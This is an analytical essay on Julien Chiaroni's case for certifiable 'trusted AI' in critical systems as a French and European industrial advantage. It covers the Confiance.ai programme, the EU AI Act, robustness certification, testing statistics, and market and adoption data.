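# Julien Chiaroni's case for trusted AI as a French and European industrial advantage

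## Who Julien Chiaroni is and what trusted AI means

Julien Chiaroni directed the French state's Grand Défi ("grand challenge") on artificial intelligence at the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the office under the prime minister that manages France's public investment programmes. The Grand Défi was a public programme to make AI systems secure, reliable and fit for certification. From about 2021 to 2022 he argued for *IA de confiance*, or trusted AI, meaning AI whose makers can show with evidence that it is reliable, safe and compliant with the rules. He expected it to give French and European industry a competitive edge and more digital sovereignty, meaning a state or region's ability to control the technology it depends on. He was describing the aims of a programme he ran, so his forecasts call for caution.

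### The Grand Défi

The Grands Défis are public investment programmes that each address one hard technological problem. PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* links them to the Innovation and Industry Fund, which dates from January 2018 and pays for disruptive innovation in strategic French industries. *AI Grand Challenges* lists five programmes, including ones on energy storage and biomedicine production. Two have AI in their titles, one on medical diagnosis and Chiaroni's, on "securing, certifying and making reliable systems based on artificial intelligence".

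In *Building trust*, an article for a French journal on digital policy, Chiaroni (2021) argued that before industry could rely on AI in dangerous settings, it had to design the systems safely, learn how to assess them, and create standards for eventually certifying them. The Grand Défi has the same three parts. Confiance.ai, a research programme, built the engineering tools. Other projects worked on assessing particular applications, including PRISSMA at Université Gustave Eiffel, which covered autonomous vehicles. AFNOR, the French standards body, led the work on standards. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), a white paper Michel Morvan edited for Confiance.ai, also describes the programme as the "technological pillar" alongside two others, one of which is standardisation.

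### Confiance.ai

Work on Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for trust) began in January 2021, and the partners presented it to the public on 1 July. The launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), lists thirteen founders. Nine were companies: Airbus and Safran from aerospace, Renault and Valeo from the car industry, Thales and Naval Group from defence, the industrial gas producer Air Liquide, and the IT firms Atos and Sopra Steria. Two were public research bodies, the CEA (originally the atomic energy commission) and Inria, the national institute for computer science. The other two were IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, which ran the programme. Both are French technological research institutes, where companies and public laboratories do applied research together.

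Most of the nine companies make the kind of product the tools were for, so the future users of Confiance.ai were also designing it. Six of them were among the eight industrial groups that signed a manifesto in July 2019, before the programme began, and pledged to make AI a source of growth and jobs in their sectors.

The budget was €45 million for 2021 to 2024. Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, then the transport minister, said at the launch that €30 million came from the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, a state investment programme. The other €15 million presumably came from the partners. The founders also announced more than 300 full-time equivalents in Toulouse and in Saclay, near Paris. That number probably counts person-years over the whole programme, unless employers paid part of the salaries from outside the budget. Employing 300 people for four years would have left about €37,500 per person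 per year, which is low for research engineers.

With this money the partners planned a platform of software tools and methods covering the life of an AI-based product, from design and validation to deployment and maintenance. The platform was meant to be "sovereign" and open, to cut development costs and to guarantee that products worked properly. The first target sectors were cars, aircraft, energy, digital services, automated manufacturing, defence and shipping. The French trade news site ActuIA reported that by October 2022 the thirteen founders had become a group of nearly fifty, including twelve start-ups and small companies and several university laboratories, and that the group had a doctoral programme of eight theses and four postdoctoral posts. The programme ended in September 2024.

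### Critical systems and the problem with deep learning

Chiaroni starts from the harm that an error can do. He borrows an example from Florence Parly, then minister of the armies. If a machine that plays Go or picks a film for Sunday evening makes a mistake, the worst result is a spoiled evening, but a self-driving car that makes a wrong decision can cause a serious accident. He calls applications with such serious risks critical, including medical diagnosis and industrial control. Thales (2025) similarly defines a critical system as one whose failure can cause death, severe injury, substantial material damage or environmental harm. Its list of sectors includes aviation, nuclear power and banking payments, so a system can count as critical without putting anyone in physical danger.

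Engineers have certified software for aircraft and trains for decades. Their methods are hard to apply to deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, because developers estimate a deep-learning model from large quantities of data instead of writing it line by line. They can inspect the model's inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Chiaroni argues that, as a result, the user does not know how the system works and the designer does not know how to guarantee that it will work properly. A task such as "recognise a pedestrian" is also hard to specify fully, and without a full specification a tester has no complete list of requirements to check the product against.

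Chiaroni describes an AI system as data, one or more algorithms, and the electronics they run on, and says its behaviour depends on where and how people use it. Trust, and later certification, therefore has to cover all the components, not just the algorithm, as well as the context of use and the product's whole life.

### The terms, with an aircraft part as example

Suppose a supplier wants to sell a camera unit that uses a neural network to recognise the runway and help pilots line up for landing. An error close to the ground could kill people, so the unit is a critical system.

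The supplier must first define the unit's domain of use (*domaine d'emploi*), the conditions for which engineers have designed it and shown that it works. These might be paved runways, daylight and visibility above a certain limit. Much of Chiaroni's account of evidence depends on this idea, though the English translation of his article obscures it slightly by using both "use case" and "field of use" for the term. The training data must represent the domain, the tests must cover it, and the unit must stay inside it. He leaves open which measures suit the assessment best and how many tests are enough. Real landings are too few and too expensive to supply all the tests, so he would also use simulation, with scenarios drawn from the domain of use. But a simulated landing counts as evidence only if somebody has first checked the simulator and others can repeat the test and get the same result.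 Good design tools should also reduce the amount of testing at the end by producing evidence along the way.

A standard is an agreed technical document that sets out, for instance, how to test such a network and what to record. In aviation, these standards are still in development. Thales (2026) points to the AI roadmap of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and to two industry groups, EUROCAE's working group 114 and SAE's G-34 committee, which are jointly writing guidelines for certifying AI.

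Certification is a formal finding, usually by an independent body, that a product meets stated requirements. EASA is the central authority for it in European aviation, and our supplier's camera would need it to be used in a cockpit. A label is a mark, often voluntary, showing that a product meets a published set of criteria. It might help the supplier win customers, but it would not replace certification. People in the debate do not always distinguish the two. A joint interview that Chiaroni and Arno Pons, of the think tank Digital New Deal, gave to ActuIA in July 2022 describes labels as the means by which manufacturers "certify their compliance with the law".

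### How wide the word "trusted" is

Chiaroni sorts the requirements for trusted AI into three overlapping groups. The first, responsibility, covers ethics and fundamental rights, and the standard example is discrimination by a biased algorithm. The second, reliability and explainability, requires that the system can inform people of its limits and the reasons for its decisions, and that errors can be traced afterwards. It also includes two technical properties: robustness, which means giving correct answers even in unknown situations or under attack, and controllability, which means doing what people expect and nothing else. The third is certification, and the level required depends on the sector and the risk.

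Chiaroni wants certification only for applications that require it. This is the position in the 2021 article *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, whose title begins "towards trust, or even certification". The English title, *Building trust: Certifying systems based on artificial intelligence*, omits that qualification.

Others in the French government used the phrase more narrowly. At the launch of Confiance.ai, Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, equated trusted AI with AI for critical systems. In November 2021 the Ministère de l'Économie (2021) defined it as the technologies that would make it possible to evaluate, audit and certify algorithms. The first definition covers a class of products and the second a class of tools, so a market forecast for one may not hold for the other. The definitions share the requirement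 that someone be able to show that the system works as it should. English texts use both "trusted" and "trustworthy" for the same French expression.

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations increase with risk. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, counts eight prohibited practices, including social scoring, most of which have conditions and exceptions. The next category, high-risk systems, covers products, and safety components of products, that existing EU law already requires an outside assessor to check. It also covers 25 uses in eight fields such as critical infrastructure, education and employment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data,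 keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before putting a system on the market, they must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a product against legal requirements. Late in the negotiations, legislators added separate, lighter rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

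Conformity assessment under the Act need not involve an independent body. In one procedure the provider checks its own system, and in the other an outside organisation examines the provider's quality management. Ho-Dac observes that the Act makes self-assessment widely available to providers who follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a product a presumption of meeting the law once the EU has cited them. Ho-Dac would have preferred outside assessors for at least some high-risk systems in large-scale use. Certification in Chiaroni's sense is therefore stricter than what the Act requires of many companies.

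The camera unit from the earlier example would not go through this procedure. For products covered by eight sector laws, including those on civil aviation, road vehicles, railways and marine equipment, the Act mainly amends those laws so that future rules under them take the requirements for high-risk AI into account. The Act does not cover systems for purely military use. Aircraft, cars, ships and defence are four of the seven sectors that Confiance.ai chose to start with. In 2021 Chiaroni presented the programme as a technical "framework" for the coming regulation, but much of what its founders build is linked to the Act through sector law.

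### The record of his views

Chiaroni's published statements are few, and all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the adoption of the AI Act in 2024. The longest is the article of March 2021, which appeared a month before the Commission proposed the Act and relies on the white paper that preceded the proposal. There are also a short quotation in the press release of July 2021 and slides from his talks. ActuIA's *Julien Chiaroni*, an index page, links seven news items to his name, dated from 26 May 2021 to 7 October 2022. The last concerns a plan for a Franco-German label with VDE, the German association for electrical engineering.

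The July 2022 interview was about a Digital New Deal report with 18 proposals on trusted AI and sovereignty. The answers are not attributed to Chiaroni or Pons individually, but some mention "our think tank", which suggests that Pons gave them. The interview is therefore good evidence of a position Chiaroni put his name to, but weaker evidence of his own wording or emphasis.

Former partners have continued to make similar arguments without him. IRT SystemX (2025) holds that the value of AI depends less on the models than on how acceptable it is and how well companies can integrate it into their systems. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the institute's director, Paul Labrogère, said in ActuIA's *Confiance.ai* that the programme had formed the world's largest community for industrial and responsible AI. Both statements come from an organisation with a stake in the programme's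 reputation, and neither shows whether Chiaroni still holds the views he set out in 2021.

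## The argument in Chiaroni's own texts and talks

Chiaroni's article of March 2021 contains only the technical half of his case. Across that article and his later statements, he argues that manufacturers keep deep-learning systems out of critical products because nobody can guarantee how the systems will behave. He considers France strong in the disciplines that could supply the guarantee. He says regulators will soon demand one, and that the companies that can provide it will win markets and depend less on foreign technology.

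### From opacity to economic opportunity

Chiaroni presents opacity as an obstacle to AI in industry rather than to AI in general. Search engines, recommendation systems and voice assistants spread despite being opaque because their mistakes seldom hurt anyone. In his view, some obligations still apply to them, and he cites a 2016 French law that requires public administrations to tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them and to explain its rules on request. A driverless car must meet much stricter requirements. Chiaroni mentions that altered inputs have sometimes fooled automated steering, and gives the example of a Tesla driving against the traffic.

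Chiaroni argues that the guarantee has to cover the whole system. His example is a decision-support tool in which a learning algorithm extracts rules from a large database and a separate rule engine applies them. Both could work as designed and the tool could still give bad advice, perhaps because the database was out of date. Testing only the learning algorithm would miss that. The work of proof therefore falls largely to companies that assemble the product, such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. That helps his case, though he does not draw this economic consequence.

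In *Programme « Confiance.ai »*, he credited France with "undeniable" assets: excellent research in mathematics, AI, engineering and dependability, the discipline of showing that a machine will keep working safely. These assets are useful if industry has clever models but lacks proof that they are dependable. But he did not compare France with other countries. As he noted in his article, Germany's standards institute had published a roadmap for AI standards in November 2020, two months before work on Confiance.ai began. The French partners were also preparing a complementary programme with Québec, so some of the know-how was going to be shared outside Europe from the start.

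The consortium, more than Chiaroni, links trusted AI to regulation. In the same release, its founders predicted that the ability to explain an algorithm's decisions, or to prove that it works properly, would soon be "decisive". They added that mastering these technologies mattered for digital sovereignty and for applying the coming EU rules. In his own quotation, Chiaroni speaks only of offering a technical framework for the Commission's proposal.

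Chiaroni states his economic conclusion in part of one sentence in the 2021 article, calling guarantees for critical applications a real economic opportunity. He gives no prices, names no competitors, and doesn't explain why the first company to offer proof would keep its lead.

### What counts as evidence

Chiaroni's three groups of requirements are responsibility, reliability with explainability, and certification, and they differ in kind. For responsibility, he offers principles but no test, and refers to existing charters such as the Montréal Declaration of 2018 and the guidelines of the EU's expert group. Reliability consists of properties that engineers can try to measure. Certification adds no new property, because an assessor only checks the others. He also observes that results on robustness or reproducibility give people information about a system and so partly explain it. On this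 view, engineers can gain some confidence in a network without knowing how it works internally.

Much of the evidence should come from the design stage. In *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, he asks for new tools in three branches of engineering:

- Data engineering has to produce a checked database that represents the domain of use.
- Algorithm engineering has to include validation and verification, which ask whether the software does the right job and whether it does the job correctly.
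- System engineering has to deal with the customer's needs, the limits of the hardware, the human interface and maintenance.

For algorithms, Chiaroni cites Zhang and colleagues' *Efficient neural network robustness certification with general activation functions* (2018), where "certification" means a mathematical bound, not an official approval. Suppose a network classifies an image *x* as "pedestrian" because that class gets the highest score. The method finds a distance ε such that "pedestrian" keeps the highest score for every image within ε of *x*. Because there are too many such images to test one by one, it bounds each nonlinear step of the network above and below with simpler functions and carries those bounds through the layers. The classification is certain to hold within the resulting ε, which is usually smaller than the true limit.

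This proves only that small changes to the pixels will not alter the network's answer for this image. The answer could be wrong, and the network might not recognise the same person at dusk, so testers still have to cover the rest of the domain.

How many tests they need is one of the questions Chiaroni leaves open, and elementary statistics shows why it is hard to answer. If serious failures happen at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester must bring that chance down to 5 per cent, which takes *n* ≈ 3/λ. For a limit of one failure per million kilometres, the vehicle must cover about three million kilometres without a failure.

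Chiaroni proposes using simulation to reduce that burden. He wants simulators that different companies can connect and reuse, with scenarios that also cover likely changes in the domain of use. To make the results acceptable to a regulator, he suggests setting requirements for the simulator, feeding it real data and comparing its output with real tests. He describes the outcome as evidence for assessment and "pre-certification", which allows for further checks before the final decision.

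He also wanted voluntary standards, partly to secure digital sovereignty and partly to prepare for questions such as liability in health care and transport. Yet the drafts he listed came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and covered terminology, computational methods and risk management. A French company can influence an ISO standard, but once ISO publishes it, competitors everywhere can use it. Thales' *AI for Critical Systems* (2025) still calls for new or stronger standards and certification before AI enters critical systems.

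### A driverless shuttle, from specification to approval

PRISSMA, the Grand Défi project on autonomous vehicles, worked on the approval of driverless shuttles. Its process starts with a specification, continues with tests in simulation, in controlled conditions and on the road, and ends with an approval file. *Programme « Confiance.ai »* records that, at the launch of Confiance.ai, the transport minister announced a full set of French rules for automated vehicles and said that the country therefore needed AI that was safe, effective and *homologable*, or fit for official approval.

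Suppose an operator wants to run a shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. The specification defines the domain of use: this route, a low maximum speed, and no snow. It also lists what the shuttle must do if a pedestrian steps out, a sensor fails, or it starts to snow. In that last case, the shuttle might have to stop and call a human operator.

Engineers then run the software through thousands of simulated variants, such as a child behind a parked van, low sun or a wet road. They repeat a sample of these scenarios on a closed track with the real vehicle and dummy pedestrians. The track tests check both the shuttle and the simulator. If the real vehicle takes longer to brake than the simulated one, the engineers have to correct the simulator, and its earlier results become much weaker evidence.

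Road tests come last because they expose the public to risk. They can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate, but they cannot supply most of the proof. A shuttle that covers 180 kilometres a day would need about 45 years to complete the three million kilometres in the calculation above, and a substantial change to its software could force the operator to start again. The approval file therefore has to combine the specification, the records of the training data, the checks on the simulator, the results from track and road, and the known limits of the vehicle. The approving authority can then check the evidence for each requirement.

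Here the commercial advantage would come from reuse. The operator needs a new domain of use and new tests for a second route, but a company with a validated simulator and a library of scenarios can prepare the second file faster than the first. This is a plausible source of profit, though an experienced American or Chinese supplier would benefit in the same way.

### The 2022 report with Arno Pons

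The 18 proposals that Chiaroni and Pons discussed with ActuIA come from *Trusted AI, a strategic opportunity for digital and industrial sovereignty*, which Digital New Deal published in June 2022. Both men share the positions described below.

They wanted official labels because, they argued, powerful firms would become even more opaque if private companies labelled themselves. Their scheme has a "separation of powers" in which charters set out values, regulation turns into harmonised standards, and separate bodies audit, certify and investigate. They also proposed "a European NIST or LNE" (the American standards institute and the French national testing laboratory) to issue EU labels that would also carry weight abroad. Chiaroni described the later Franco-German label in similar terms to Euro Security, as a bilateral project designed to become European.

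The proposals on industry went further than those in the 2021 article. Chiaroni and Pons called for joint governance of AI and data, and for an industrial alliance on AI modelled on Gaia-X, a European data-sharing project. They also proposed "InfraTech", a grouping of start-ups that make software infrastructure. Large platforms benefit from markets where the winner takes nearly everything, while small companies each have to pay to reach customers on their own. A shared layer of software would cut that cost and let many small suppliers make a credible joint offer.

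They contrasted this European "AI of the Enlightenment" with American AI, which they called purely commercial, and with Chinese AI that monitors and rates citizens. The contrast works better as a slogan than as an analysis, because it compares an ideal with two unflattering descriptions of practice, and because American makers of aircraft and medical devices also have to satisfy safety regulators.

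The interview also weakens the argument by widening it. Chiaroni and Pons speak of credit, job recommendations and health, and hope that European industry will use trusted AI to win or win back markets that Big Tech dominates. In 2021, however, Chiaroni argued that a lack of guarantees blocks AI in critical products but does little to stop it in search or recommendation. Big Tech grew in the markets where customers did not insist on such guarantees. A supplier of certified flight software has reason to expect demand, but a European rival to a search engine would need to offer customers some other reason to switch, unless the law obliged them to ask for guarantees.

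### The restatement in "AI is law"

In May 2025, Digital New Deal published another report on the theme, *AI is law* (Bernard, 2025), which Pons helped to coordinate. Chiaroni was not an author. Bernard argues that European law can be both a shield and a weapon, because it keeps out competitors who ignore it and leads foreign companies that comply to carry European values elsewhere. His example is Facebook, which announced in 2018 that it would give users worldwide the new privacy protections prompted by the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR).

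Bernard also describes two French advertising start-ups that received public warnings from the data protection authority in 2018. Fidzup went into liquidation, which its co-founder blamed on the warning. Singlespot corrected its practices and used its compliance to reassure customers. The two cases support the modest claim that proof of compliance can help a company whose customers are already worried. Bernard concedes that the largest firms seem to gain more of an advantage from the GDPR, which is a difficulty for a think tank that wants to reduce Big Tech's dominance.

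In a departure from the 2022 interview, he describes the Americans as having chosen self-regulation and the Chinese as moving towards clear rules from the outset. Regulation would then no longer set Europe apart from China, although Bernard still distinguishes a democratic European version. The InfraTech idea seems to have survived. He mentions €150 million from the Commission for "smart middleware" developed by two consortia, one of which, InfrateX, began at Digital New Deal.

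### Foreign firms can comply too

Chiaroni's method does not depend on a company's nationality. An American supplier can also define a domain of use, validate a simulator and apply for the same certificate. Bernard even counts foreign compliance as a success, but compliance distinguishes European firms less as more foreign firms comply. Spreading European rules can therefore undermine the separate aim of protecting European firms.

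Chiaroni's own material contains evidence of competition from the US. In slides for a NATO conference, he noted that a US commission was promoting the same priorities, and the proposal for a "European NIST" takes an American institution as one of its models. If the US also wants reliable and testable AI, Europe cannot count on being alone in developing it.

The best reply is that an advantage can be worth having without being exclusive. Companies that help to write a standard understand it early, and those that have prepared several approval files know what assessors will ask. European manufacturers also own the aircraft programmes, car platforms and test data that the evidence is about. On this reading, trusted AI lets Airbus or Valeo add AI to their existing products before rivals do. This would defend existing industrial strengths and give Europe a temporary lead in some sectors, a smaller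 gain than winning back markets from Big Tech.

### Certified and still dependent

A certified product can also contain foreign technology. Chiaroni's list of components includes data, algorithms and electronics, and a European company may buy the last two from abroad. JFD (2026), a French technology network that studied the AI supply chain with the consultancy EY, warns that technological dependence calls Europe's digital, industrial and strategic autonomy into question. A speaker told an inquiry at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that relying on foreign digital services and mainly American software means a direct loss of value added. The speaker said that at best 28 per cent stays in the country, against an average of about 42 per cent for platforms and cloud computing.

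Jean-Paul Smets, founder of the free-software company Nexedi, goes further and argues that a trust scheme can increase dependence in "Digital trust or autonomy, we must choose" (Annales des Mines, *La souveraineté numérique*, 2023). His example is SecNumCloud, the security qualification that the French cybersecurity agency awards to cloud providers. Smets found four qualified infrastructure services on the July 2023 list. Three ran on software from VMware and one on software from Cisco, both American companies.

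Smets argues that the qualification requirements favor large French firms that resell American technology over small European developers. An applicant must document its procedures and have its subcontractors approved, which is easier for a large company with few suppliers. Applicants that use free software must check each contribution line by line, while for closed software a contract with the vendor can be enough. Atos and Thales, two founders of Confiance.ai, both worked with American suppliers: Atos offered a service built on VMware, and Thales had announced a "trusted cloud" partnership with Google. Smets expected the same policy to have the same effect in AI.

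Smets has a commercial interest, since his company sells competing cloud software, and his evidence comes from the cloud market, not AI. SecNumCloud mainly examines how a provider manages security, whereas Chiaroni wants evidence of how a product behaves in its domain of use. A small company could produce that evidence if it had good, affordable tools, and the Confiance.ai platform was meant to be open. InfraTech was also aimed at the kind of company that Smets says SecNumCloud shuts out. Still, his objection would apply to any scheme whose paperwork costs a start-up as much as it costs Thales.

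His alternative is transparency. Supplier and customer would go through a shared list of risks, including who holds the encryption keys, how quickly the supplier repairs known flaws and how the customer can check the answers, and the customer would then decide which risks to accept. This is closer to Chiaroni's position than the article's title suggests, because both men want evidence that somebody can examine, though they differ over who should judge it. An independent assessor is hard to replace for a passenger boarding a driverless shuttle, who cannot negotiate over a list of risks as an industrial buyer can.

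Chiaroni's best defence on foreign components is his insistence on considering the whole system. A manufacturer that has to document its training data and the behaviour of its chips has grounds to reject a supplier that will not disclose this information. It may also prefer a small network trained on its own data to a general model from abroad. Chiaroni placed AI within a wider base of digital trust that includes infrastructure, data and electronics, so he did not treat certified AI as sufficient for sovereignty. But being able to inspect a foreign chip does not enable a manufacturer to make one, so certification would not keep production running if the supplier stopped deliveries.

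At another hearing of the inquiry at the Assemblée nationale, a witness who used to draft French, European and UN regulation warned that rules will be evaded or prove unenforceable without an industrial policy and companies able to stand up to the American and Chinese giants. This warning is a more serious problem for Bernard, who gives law the leading role, than for Chiaroni. The Grand Défi was itself industrial policy, and Chiaroni wanted companies to have the engineering tools by the time the rules arrived.

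## What market studies show about demand for trusted AI

Chiaroni put no figure on the economic opportunity in his 2021 article, but he later spoke of "an estimated market of more than 50 billion (€)". His own institution, the SGPI, had commissioned that estimate from EY-Parthenon, the strategy arm of the consultancy EY.

### The €52 billion estimate

EY-Parthenon studied industrial companies in Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific to identify the uses of AI that need a high level of trust before a company can deploy them. It valued this market at €52 billion. ActuIA, which reported the results, describes the figure in one place as covering "several sectors studied" and in another as the market "in France".

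The French Ministry of the Economy's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), a press kit that cites EY's interim report, puts worldwide private investment in AI projects in nine sectors at €80 billion in 2021, of which €52 billion went to applications that need trust.

Other figures in ActuIA's article also show that the €52 billion market can't cover only France. EY put companies' AI budgets worldwide at more than €230 billion in 2020. France produces roughly 3 per cent of world output, but €52 billion would be about 23 per cent of those budgets. The comparison is rough because the sector budgets include internal staff and the €230 billion doesn't, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. The main companies in these sectors also spend between 0.5 and 1 per cent of their revenue on AI, so €52 billion of spending implies revenue of €5.2 trillion to €10.4 trillion,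 more than twice France's 2021 GDP of about €2.5 trillion.

ActuIA also lists seven sectors in one place and nine in another. The two lists match if "energy and resources" in the shorter one combines electricity, oil and gas, and minerals and metals. The other six sectors are aeronautics, cars, railways, pharmaceuticals, banking and insurance. Chiaroni did not name a country when he quoted the estimate.

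The €52 billion is investment in the applications themselves, not in the tools or services that show they work. If a carmaker spends €10 million on a system to detect pedestrians, the whole €10 million presumably counts, even if only a small part pays for testing. A partner at EY-Parthenon told ActuIA that applications, systems and development platforms make up 85 per cent of the AI market. Computing infrastructure and help with deployment and auditing seem to make up the rest. If the same split applied to the €52 billion, they would come to less than €8 billion, and auditing would be only part of that.

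Estimates of the narrower market are much lower. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues, 2025), a market analysis for the Big Data Value Association, cites a world market of about $2.1 billion in 2023 for software and services that help companies govern AI and manage its risks. It also cites $890.6 million in 2024 for AI governance alone, so the estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster includes. According to the analysis, no independent data exist on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate field. A French supplier of testing tools should therefore plan for a world market of a few billion dollars at most. The €52 billion figure is more relevant to a company like Valeo or Airbus, which sells the finished product.

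By this estimate, applications that need trust already received 65 per cent of the AI investment in these sectors in 2021, although engineers had no agreed way to certify them. This complicates Chiaroni's argument, because companies were paying for such projects without guarantees. The lack of guarantees may still have kept them from putting the results to use.

### Why companies hold back

EY found that only 10 to 15 per cent of companies had industrialised AI, meaning they used it in their regular business, and that another 30 to 40 per cent had not got beyond limited experiments.

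ActuIA lists three possible reasons for the caution: companies had trouble getting good data, managers doubted that the investment would pay off, and the law did not settle who was liable for damage. Only the third is directly about trust. Better evidence could sometimes help with the other two, since Chiaroni's method requires a checked database and a well-tested product is a safer investment. But a manager who doubts that a maintenance tool will save money needs a business case more than a certificate. The title of EY's interim report, "Without trust, what future for artificial intelligence in industry?" (in English translation), gives trust more weight than ActuIA's list does.

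In surveys from 2025 and 2026, businesses most often cite a lack of skills as their reason for not using AI. According to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025. Eurostat also asked businesses that had considered AI why they had not used it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that 70 per cent of these businesses lacked expertise, 54 per cent cited legal uncertainty, and only 18 per cent thought AI would not be useful.

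Of the findings in these data, legal uncertainty best supports Chiaroni's case, though companies can mean different things by it. A company that does not know who will pay when a system causes harm might welcome independent evidence that the system is safe. Another may be unsure what the data protection rules or the AI Act require of it, in which case regulation is part of the problem. Slides by Perelmuter (2022), from the same period as Chiaroni's statements, give a figure for liability alone, reporting that responsibility for possible damage made 51 per cent of companies in France reluctant to use AI, against 33 per cent in Europe. Slides are weak evidence, but the figure agrees with EY's list.

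Small French companies give a different main reason for not using AI. *L'entreprise 5.0*, a report for the French Senate (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), cites a survey by the public investment bank Bpifrance with 4,722 replies from companies with up to 249 employees. Some 32 per cent had no plans to use generative AI, and 65 per cent of those saw no use for it in their business. The second figure is far above Eurostat's 18 per cent because Eurostat asked only businesses that had considered AI. In another Bpifrance survey, of 1,209 managers, 27 per cent were sceptics who opposed AI on principle and 26 per cent felt blocked by a lack of skills. Certification might reassure some of the sceptics, but it would not give a company a use for AI or staff who can run it.

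Surveys that count occasional use find much wider adoption. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, uses replies from about 6,000 companies in 12 countries to a European Central Bank (ECB) survey. About 70 per cent reported some use of AI, but according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), only 7 per cent called their use significant. The ECB found that nearly half of the companies without AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026, so evidently many of them were not waiting for a certification scheme.

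In EY's later *Gen AI & parcours client*, a consultant says that 10 to 30 per cent of generative AI pilots reach production. This figure is not comparable with the 10 to 15 per cent for 2021, which is a share of companies rather than projects. EY names opaque models, fears about reliability and a shortage of skills as causes of reluctance.

### Trust and use do not always go together

Senators Michallet and Garnier argue that French mistrust slows adoption. They cite a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 33 per cent of French respondents trusted AI, against 46 per cent worldwide. Yet 67 per cent of French respondents said they used it regularly, and in 2025, 18 per cent of French businesses used AI, only two points below the EU average. Training may explain adoption rates at least as much as trust does. The senators report that 20 per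 cent of small and medium-sized French companies offer their staff training in AI, compared with 57 per cent in Britain.

Companies can also trust the wrong systems. SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025) found that organisations trusted generative AI more than other kinds, including conventional machine learning, despite evidence that it makes errors. The survey had 2,375 respondents worldwide, half IT specialists and half business managers (SAS, *Rapport d'impact sur les données et l'IA*, 2025). SAS attributes the greater trust in generative AI to people's tendency to trust technology that seems human. If SAS is right, a fluent chatbot can win a customer's confidence without any of the evidence Chiaroni wants manufacturers to produce.

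SAS also reports that returns on AI rise with trust, and it urges companies to invest in governance and explainability, for which it sells software. But a company whose AI projects succeed will probably come to trust AI more, and will have more money for governance, so the link does not prove that trust produced the returns.

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary business software. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists analysing written language as the most common use in 2025, at 11.8 per cent of businesses, ahead of creating images, video or audio at 9.5 per cent. Chiaroni's argument does not cover such uses, so the rise in AI use from 7.7 per cent of businesses in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025 does not refute it or give it much support.

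The European Commission's *Stratégie pour l'application de l'IA* (2025) describes AI adoption in European health care as limited and uneven. It cites poor access to good data, uneven infrastructure, and a lack of AI skills and confidence among health professionals. Lack of confidence is an obstacle, but a hospital with incompatible computer systems would still struggle to install a certified diagnostic tool.

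### What buyers choose and pay for

Purchases are better evidence of demand than opinions, and in general software they suggest that demand for certification is weak. American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), according to a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, described by the cybersecurity news site The Record. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the job. The chairs considered this a security risk and wanted a legal ban on the models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, because buyers had not avoided them of their own accord.

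European buyers have not put sovereignty first either. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports that European companies buy AI almost entirely from American cloud providers, and attributes slow adoption more to scarce capital and skills than to regulation. Some buyers may have found no European product that met their needs, but their choices still count against the hope Chiaroni shared with Pons in 2022 that trusted AI would win back markets from Big Tech.

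None of the surveys cited here measures how much buyers would pay for trust. A direct test would compare similar products with and without a certificate, or examine tenders in which the buyer gave extra points for one. Byrne and colleagues write that many organisations now see compliance as a way to stand out, and that companies with strong safeguards gain in reputation. But they say it is uncertain whether compliance will bring a market advantage. Their doubt is more credible because their association promotes trustworthy AI.

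They also report that some suppliers are redesigning products to stay out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The maker of a tool that screens job applications, for instance, might leave the final hiring decision to a person. If customers paid well for proof of compliance, more suppliers would have a reason to accept the stricter category and advertise it. A small company may still avoid the category because it cannot afford the upfront cost.

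### Aircraft and medical devices

An airline has less freedom than DoorDash, because aviation law does not allow it to fly with a cheaper, uncertified cockpit camera to help pilots land. Suppliers cannot sell the camera without certification, so certification is valuable because it gives them access to the market, and buyers have no legal uncertified version to compare prices with. All approved suppliers have to meet the requirement, so a supplier gains an edge only if it gets approval sooner or at lower cost. Byrne and colleagues therefore expect demand for validated AI to be strongest in highly regulated industries, including certified medical devices and software for power grids.

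The people an AI system puts at risk are often not the ones who bought it. In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, a family about to board a plane sees a sign reading "AI inside" and has to decide whether to get on. A Thales researcher tells them they can, because an engineering framework guarantees safety. The family can't inspect that framework, and a patient can't inspect the engineering behind a diagnostic tool that processes their scan. A company choosing a customer service model, however, can try several, and it mostly bears the consequences of a bad choice itself.

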